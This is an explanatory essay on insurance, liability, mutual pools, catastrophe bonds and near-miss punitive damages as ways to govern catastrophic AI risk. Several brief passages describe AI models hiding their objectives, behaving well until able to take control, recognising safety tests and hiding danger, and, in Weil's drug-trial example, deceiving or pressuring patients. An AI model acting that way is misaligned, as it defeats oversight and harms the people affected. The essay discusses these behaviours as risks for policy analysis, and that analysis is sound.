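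Even developers that could pay for the harm they cause may take too little care. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) attributes this mainly to competition and overconfidence. Developers are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. A company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with rivals that did not pay, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. The developer most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most. An insurer is outside this race, and the law requires it to hold capital against rare losses. But insurers also compete with one another, and some have charged too little for a risk to win business.

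### What nuclear insurance achieved

American nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large reactor must now buy about $500 million of liability cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The country has about 95 reactors, so the two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses.

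Insurers inspect nuclear plants, rate their safety and model the risk of accidents. Trout gives them part of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents, though government inspectors also monitored the plants. Insurers also estimated the risk more accurately than the government did. By the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000. There have been too few accidents to show whether 1 in 400 was more accurate than, say, 1 in 1,000, but the government's figure was clearly too optimistic.

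The cap on liability makes private insurers more willing to take part, but also removes the operators' financial reason to prevent losses above $16 billion. The scheme would be harder to copy for AI because it spreads the cost of an accident over many reactors. Five AI developers would each have to contribute about $3 billion to provide the same sum.

### What cyber insurance did not

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw a more pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity. They doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to become safer.

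Cyber insurers have made good profits, but an insurer can profit without knowing which customers are careful. Suppose two companies of the same size could each suffer a $10 million breach, one with a 1% annual chance and the other with a 5% chance. The insurer expects to pay $600,000 a year in total. If it charges each company $400,000, it expects a profit of $200,000, but neither company can lower its premium by improving its security. For years, cyber insurers relied heavily on annual questionnaires in which customers described their own defences.

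Some insurers also found it cheaper to reduce their customers' liability than to reduce the harm. After a breach, they sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could be evidence of negligence. This made the customer less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to suffer the same attack again.

Trout accepts much of this criticism but points out that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also argues that even crude prices have some effect. If the premium depends on how widely a company deploys its AI, the company has a reason to expand more slowly, but not to make each deployment safer.

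To counter the legal manoeuvres, Trout proposes making companies disclose incidents and making developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody can prove negligence. Insurers would then gain little from hiding evidence. When American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories were modernising in those years anyway, so insurance was probably only part of the reason for the fall.

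### The market in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. AIUC and other start-ups are trying to offer cover for these risks, but mostly to companies that sell or use AI products. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they need, because insurers are wary of lawsuits worth billions of dollars.

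Other insurers may be covering AI disasters unintentionally, because their policies neither mention nor exclude AI. A large loss could lead them all to exclude it at once, as insurers did with terrorism after September 2001. Some construction projects then stalled because banks would not lend without terrorism cover. An exercise like the one proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) could show insurers in advance how much they might have to pay.

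Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

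Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning in Anthropic's prospectus is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given other parties some indemnities (promises to cover their losses) with no upper limit.

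Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives and behaviour. An insurer inspecting the models would face the same difficulty, probably with less access and less expertise.

The largest companies may respond by insuring themselves. Google and Microsoft already use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive can set money aside for a loss, but the money comes from the same corporate group that caused the harm. The captive also has little independence to refuse cover or demand expensive safeguards.

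### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout therefore wants governments to require large amounts of cover for catastrophes only, and to ban developers from using a captive to meet the requirement. A broader requirement that included copyright claims and other routine harms would do less good, because customers and courts already give developers a reason to prevent those harms. The ideal insurer would be a single specialist, preferably a mutual, that covers the few leading developers. If there were several insurers, a developer could choose the most lenient.

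Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) argue for such a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are a poor substitute, because lawyers settle most cases without experts finding out what went wrong. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC.

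The developers themselves would pay, up to the total they had contributed or promised. Suppose five developers each contribute $2 billion and agree to pay up to $5 billion more after a disaster. The mutual could then pay at most $35 billion. If one member caused an attack that did $100 billion of damage, the mutual could cover about a third of it.

Each member would have a reason to inspect the others, since it would pay a fifth of the cost of their accidents. But members could agree to inspect one another leniently. They might not criticise dangerous behaviour they all share, because fixing it would cost everyone money. Independent directors and inspectors could help, as could a government regulator that sets a minimum standard.

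Nuclear power is only a partial precedent for a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants, while a pool of private insurers covers harm to the public. Many nuclear operators also sell power in separate regions, so they lose little by sharing safety information, whereas AI developers are direct rivals and would worry about their secrets. Shipping is a closer match, because shipowners compete with one another and their mutuals cover harm to other people. These mutuals insure over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But they spread their losses over thousands of ships, while a fault shared by several AI models could cause losses for every member of an AI mutual at once.

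A voluntary mutual might also struggle to control its most reckless member. US law exempts insurers from many federal competition rules, but Trout notes a mutual still could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. If it raised that developer's premium, the developer could leave, unless the law required it to stay insured. If the industry does not form a mutual, Trout suggests the government could set up a pool in which private insurers would have to offer the cover jointly.

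### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside both industries. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money in advance and receive a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money they put up if a defined disaster happens. Reti and Weil propose a version for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, so the payout would not depend on an insurer remaining solvent after the disaster.

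They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year, and that, because the risk is new, they would demand four to six times that amount as extra compensation. The developers would therefore pay:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion disaster.

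The bonds are also meant to make developers safer. Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay more. But at the proposed size, the difference would be tiny. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If a bad score doubled its payment from $10 million to $20 million a year, the extra cost would be about 0.03% of its annualized revenue. The payments would have to be perhaps a hundred times larger before they could affect a decision to release a model.

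Investors would have a reason to check the risk, since their own money would be at stake. But a fund with a small holding in each of many bonds would probably rely on the safety index. Whoever produces the index would then have the role that credit rating agencies had before 2008, and should not depend on the developers for income. Bonds of any size would help, because developers would have to publish safety data and accept outside audits before anyone would invest.

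Defining a disaster is another difficulty. If the bonds pay out only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. A trigger based on something measurable, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but could miss a disaster that took an unexpected form. A third option is to pay out when losses from AI across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments over who was to blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into a protected account and a court decides whether to release it.

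They also hope that bond prices would provide a public estimate of the risk, and that investors' refusal to buy would be a warning. This seems only partly right. Bond prices can fall when the risk has not changed, as happened with hurricane bonds in 1998. Prices of AI bonds would be even harder to interpret, because an AI disaster would probably also bring down technology shares. Investors who own those shares may demand a high return on the bonds even if they think a disaster is very unlikely.

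### Making rivals or taxpayers pay

Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability would provide much more money. If a developer could not pay for all the harm it caused, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents this as a way to compensate more victims and to slow the race between developers, who would have a reason to cooperate on safety.

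Suppose the developer responsible for $100 billion of damage can pay only $20 billion. Four rivals would owe the remaining $80 billion, or $20 billion each. Unless the law set a cap, they could owe everything they had. Some might fail too, especially since investors would probably be selling shares in every AI company after such a disaster. The scheme could therefore create systemic risk, with one developer's failure bringing down the others.

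The rivals would have a strong joint reason to inspect one another but a weaker one individually. If inspection cut the annual chance of this disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would save the four rivals $40 million a year, or $10 million each. None of them would pay for a $15 million inspection alone, though it would be a good investment for the group. Friedman thinks developers might form a mutual to solve this problem, as many large US law firms have done. They would also need a legal right to inspect, since a company is unlikely to show a competitor its unreleased models voluntarily.

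Under the plan in *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb frequent but smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure against catastrophes, so taxpayers would pay for the worst losses. Trout would instead use the industry pool to cover catastrophes. Trout's arrangement is better if inspection matters more than spreading small losses, because it gives developers a direct stake in preventing the worst outcomes. Stetler's plan may be easier to start, since smaller losses are easier to price and pay.

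Reinsurance covers only what insurers have agreed to cover. Suppose the developer responsible for the $100 billion disaster has a $10 billion policy, and the government reinsures it on terms like those of the US terrorism programme, paying 80% of the insurer's losses above an assumed $2 billion deductible. The government would pay $6.4 billion and the insurer $3.6 billion. The other $90 billion would fall on the developer and, once its money ran out, on the victims. The insurer would also have less reason to inspect the developer than if it had to pay the full $10 billion.

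Trout's best argument for a government backstop is that one already exists informally. A government would find it very hard to refuse help after a catastrophe, and developers may be counting on that. A formal agreement would let the government charge for the protection and require safeguards in return. The US government earned modest fees from the nuclear scheme. But to discourage risk, the fee would have to rise with the danger of each developer's models, so the government would need its own inspectors.

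### Insurers or auditors?

Some lawmakers and companies prefer private auditors, as the White House accord does. Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers) that an auditor chosen by the developer loses nothing if it is too lenient, whereas an insurer would have to pay for the resulting harm. For example, car insurers pay when a driver injures someone, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Weil would therefore require AI developers to carry liability insurance.

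An insurer has its own money at stake, which is a good reason to trust its motives, but not necessarily its judgement. AIG did too, and it still misjudged the mortgage securities it protected.

An insurer's motive to inspect also depends on how much it could lose. If a developer has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and the insurer covers up to $500 million, the insurer expects to lose $500,000 a year. That would not justify hiring a team of experts to test the developer's models. With $50 billion of cover, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, enough to justify serious inspections, but no insurer offers a policy of that size. Until one does, a regulator could set the minimum amount of testing and let the insurer, instead of the developer, choose the testers.

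## How does a firm's failure differ from the ruin of civilisation?

Insurance and banking rules allow some firms to fail. Solvency II allows an insurer a 0.5% chance of failing each year, because society can cope when an insurer fails. Society's ability to cope depends on five conditions, none of which would survive human extinction.

### What makes a firm's ruin bearable

When a firm fails, someone outside it can cover the losses. Di Girolamo, Nan and Petracco-Giudici (2021), in *Insurance Guarantee Schemes*, count 17 EU countries with schemes that protect the customers of failed insurers. Other insurers fund these schemes, either in advance or after a failure. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, bases a proposal for shared liability among AI developers on the American guarantee schemes. For larger losses, central banks can lend and governments can use taxpayers' money.

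When a firm fails, other firms can take over its work. A guarantee scheme can transfer a failed insurer's policies to a solvent one, and in 1998 fourteen firms took over most of Long-Term Capital Management.

When a firm fails, the loss is mostly money, which capital can replace. A depositor who is owed $1,000 and gets $1,000 from a guarantee fund is no worse off, apart from the wait, but no payment can compensate someone who has died.

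There are many similar firms, so regulators can count how often they fail. Di Girolamo and colleagues assume an annual chance of failure between 0.05% and 0.5%, and cite an estimate that about 0.36% of US insurers go into liquidation each year. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction this way, because the only record is humanity's own history, which cannot include its extinction.

Physicists faced this problem around 2000, when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States could set off a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth. Researchers there and at CERN, the European laboratory, put an upper limit on the risk by noting that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reports that CERN's limit was 1 in 500 million a year. Brookhaven's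 was 1 in 500,000, but other assumptions gave anything from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion. AI researchers can't set a limit this way, because nobody has observed another world that built advanced AI.

Finally, people rewrite the rules after a failure, as the Basel Committee did after 2008. Learning from a disaster in this way requires survivors.

### Two hundred firms and one world

Each of the 200 insurers in the earlier example has a 0.5% chance of ruin each year. If they are the same size and fail independently, about one fails each year, and the other 199 can pay the failed firm's customers and take over its business. The chance that all 200 fail in the same year is about 1 in 10^460. If new firms replace the failed ones, the market can go on indefinitely.

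If one civilisation had the same 0.5% chance of ruin each year, it would have an even chance of being ruined within about 138 years, because 0.995^138 is about 0.5. No second civilisation could cover its losses or carry on its work. An annual risk that is reasonable for each of 200 insurers would therefore be reckless for the world.

Di Girolamo and colleagues' formula for how much money a guarantee scheme needs includes a measure of concentration, δ, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. For 200 equal firms, δ is 200 × (1/200)², or 0.005. For a single firm, δ is 1, and because that firm either fails or doesn't, the scheme needs either nothing or enough to cover the whole market. If the firm has a 0.5% chance of failure, a scheme designed to cope with 99% of years would need no money, while one designed for 99.9% of years would need the full amount.

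### The state as the outside payer in 2008

Having many firms protects a market much less if they fail together. If the 200 insurers are independent, then in 99 years out of 100 no more than four fail. If their fortunes have a correlation of 0.2, the formula raises that limit to about nine. If they all depend on the same event, the whole market has an even chance of ruin within 138 years, the same as the single civilisation.

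The financial crisis of 2008 fell between the failure of one firm and the ruin of civilisation. Many firms were in trouble at once, so few were healthy enough to rescue the others, and lenders who relied on their records were unprepared for a nationwide fall in house prices. But the losses were still mostly money, and the US government could still tax and borrow, so it was able to rescue firms such as AIG. Lawmakers could also rewrite the rules afterwards.

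A government can cover a failed firm's losses only if the disaster leaves it strong enough. In 2010 Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A disaster that badly damaged every large economy might leave no government able to rescue the others.

### Three sizes of AI harm

The richest developers could pay for a $10 billion AI disaster, as could insurers if they had agreed to cover it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. Other firms and regulators would still be there to learn from the disaster, though money could not make up for any deaths.

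Larger disasters can also do economic harm well beyond their direct damage. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for lives lost. Consumers' fear caused much of the rest, and the sudden withdrawal of insurance probably made the losses worse. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years. This is a worst case that draws on studies of cyberattacks, not a forecast.

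The US government could probably absorb such a loss, since the country produces about $30 trillion a year. But a developer could pay far less, and would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. If it had $50 billion, a safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save it nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil made this point in Noema magazine. In AI Frontiers, he adds that insurers have the same problem. When a possible loss is far larger than an insurer could pay, the insurer has no more at stake than an auditor who works for a fee.

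If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. Permanent loss of human control might leave people alive, but courts might no longer be able to enforce their decisions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes an assessable probability and a limited maximum loss among its criteria for an insurable risk, and neither extinction nor permanent loss of control meets them.

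| Size of harm | What still pays | What still deters | What still informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Developer's reserves, insurance, catastrophe bonds | Liability, premiums based on risk, limits and inspections | Claims records, stress tests, scenario exercises |
| Beyond insurers' capacity | Government, plus private cover up to its limits | Limits and inspections; liability only up to the developer's assets | Stress tests, scenario exercises, records of smaller losses |
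| Extinction or permanent loss of control | Nothing | Limits and inspections, if somebody enforces them in time | Stress tests, scenario exercises, near misses |

Insurance against smaller disasters might still reduce the risk of the worst ones. Weil argues that many of the same precautions help with both, such as preventing the theft of models, containing them during tests and monitoring what they do. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but think that covering related, lesser risks may help to control that risk. This is plausible for theft and containment. Insurance would help much less with a model that behaved well until it could take control, because such a model would lead to few claims beforehand.

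### Charging developers for near misses

Liability, insurance and guarantee funds all depend on somebody paying after a loss. Extinction would leave no victim to sue and no court to hear the case, so the comparison with a firm's failure seems to fail for the most serious risks. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that could not feasibly be compensated. The American judge Richard Posner discusses asteroids, collider accidents, climate change and bioterrorism in *Catastrophe* (2004). In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he complains that the law contributes little to controlling such dangers.

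Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Courts can already award these damages, which come on top of compensation and are meant to punish and deter. In an example from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an AI system has to run a trial of a risky new drug but can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system has turned out to be misaligned, but its victims are alive and a working court can still make the developer pay.

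Suppose that training and releasing this system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The developer would have to pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. Posner put that value at $600 trillion, according to Mises Daily (2006), which would make the total penalty $600 million. Weil divides it among the victims with this formula:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

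S is one victim's share of the punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that no court could remedy, here $600 million. CP is that victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total for all victims. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of extinction, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average EP across all the injuries.

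Suppose 20 patients each suffer harm worth $1 million, ten because the system deceived them (with an EP of 1) and ten because of clerical errors (with an EP of 0.2). EA is then 0.6. Each deceived patient receives punitive damages of 600 × (1/20) × (1/0.6), or $50 million, and each of the others receives $10 million. If the developer prevented only the clerical errors, it would still owe $600 million, but all of it would go to the deceived patients. If it halved the risk of extinction, it would save $300 million. The developer would therefore have a reason to reduce the risk of extinction, even though no court could ever hold it directly liable for extinction.

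The size of the penalty depends on the value placed on human lives and the probability of extinction, both of which are very hard to estimate. Posner's $600 trillion comes to only $75,000 for each of the world's eight billion people. At $10 million each, closer to the value US agencies put on preventing a death, the penalty would be $80 billion instead of $600 million. Parson found that Posner had applied cost-benefit analysis thinly and unevenly, and had not dealt with some fundamental problems in using it for catastrophes. A jury would also need to know the probability of extinction. Weil suggests that experts estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system could take it and whether it would. The result would leave out any route the experts had not considered.

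Developers of the most dangerous systems could also face penalties they could not pay. At Posner's value, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction would mean a penalty of $600 billion. A developer with $100 billion would have no financial reason to reduce that chance to 1 in 6,000, because the penalty would still take everything it had.

Near-miss damages also work only if a near miss happens first. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that they would not work for dangers unlikely to give a warning. Even occasional warnings might not be enough. Weil suggests that courts could base CT on the harm a system has actually done. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems causes such harm before it is too late, a developer would then expect to pay $60 million on average, not $600 million. A court could multiply the penalty by ten to make up for this, but only if it knew how rare the warnings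 were.

Developers might also respond by preventing the warnings but not the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and relies on EP to give more weight to injuries closely linked to the larger danger. That would help only if juries could identify those injuries.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises similar doubts and also questions whether such penalties would respect due process. In the drug trial, the developer would pay 30 times as much in punitive damages as in compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy due process.

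Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee in advance, based on a survey of experts about the risk. The fee would be due whether or not an accident ever happened, and a developer that could not afford it could not operate. To encourage honesty, the survey would use a scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the experts collectively predicted. But experts who answer honestly can still make the same mistake, and there are no past extinctions to check their estimates against.

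### Stopping before the loss

Limits, inspections and agreed stopping points are meant to prevent a disaster, so they do not depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards. If civilisation has a 0.5% chance of ruin each year, it has an even chance of ruin within 138 years, and a larger compensation fund does not by itself change that. Rules that prevented nine out of ten such disasters would reduce the annual risk to 0.05% and extend the period to almost 1,400 years.

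Somebody has to recognise a threat to civilisation before it does any harm. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines attempts to have courts stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Judges normally weigh the likely harm against the drawbacks of delay. This method fails when the harm is the end of the world, because even a tiny chance of it can outweigh any drawback, and judges are poorly placed to check the physics.

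CERN largely judged the collider's safety itself, and its conclusions became stronger as they moved up the organisation. Two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, found no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, relying on their work, wrote that there was "no conceivable danger", and CERN's policy committee then excluded "any possibility" of one. The collider has since run without catastrophe, so CERN was probably right. But an organisation that exaggerates its own safety findings would be a poor judge of when to stop. AI developers also do much of their own safety testing.

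The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga thought CERN had not ruled out every danger from its collider, and he suggested raising the collider's power in steps. AI developers could similarly agree to pause at set levels of ability and continue only after independent tests. But this approach works only if the danger first appears in a milder form. A model that recognised the tests might also hide the danger.

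A limit on each model's risk can also allow a large total risk. If every release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and developers release 50 models a year, the combined chance is about 5% a year. Regulators would therefore need to limit the risk from the whole industry as well as from each model.

Such a limit would also have to bind almost every developer. Other insurers can survive the failure of a reckless one, but one reckless AI developer could ruin everyone. Suppose ten developers each create a 0.05% annual chance of catastrophe, or about 0.5% together. If nine of them cut their risk by 90% and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to about 0.095%, and the tenth accounts for more than half of it. If the tenth is in a different country, the governments that regulate the other nine may have no power to inspect or stop it.
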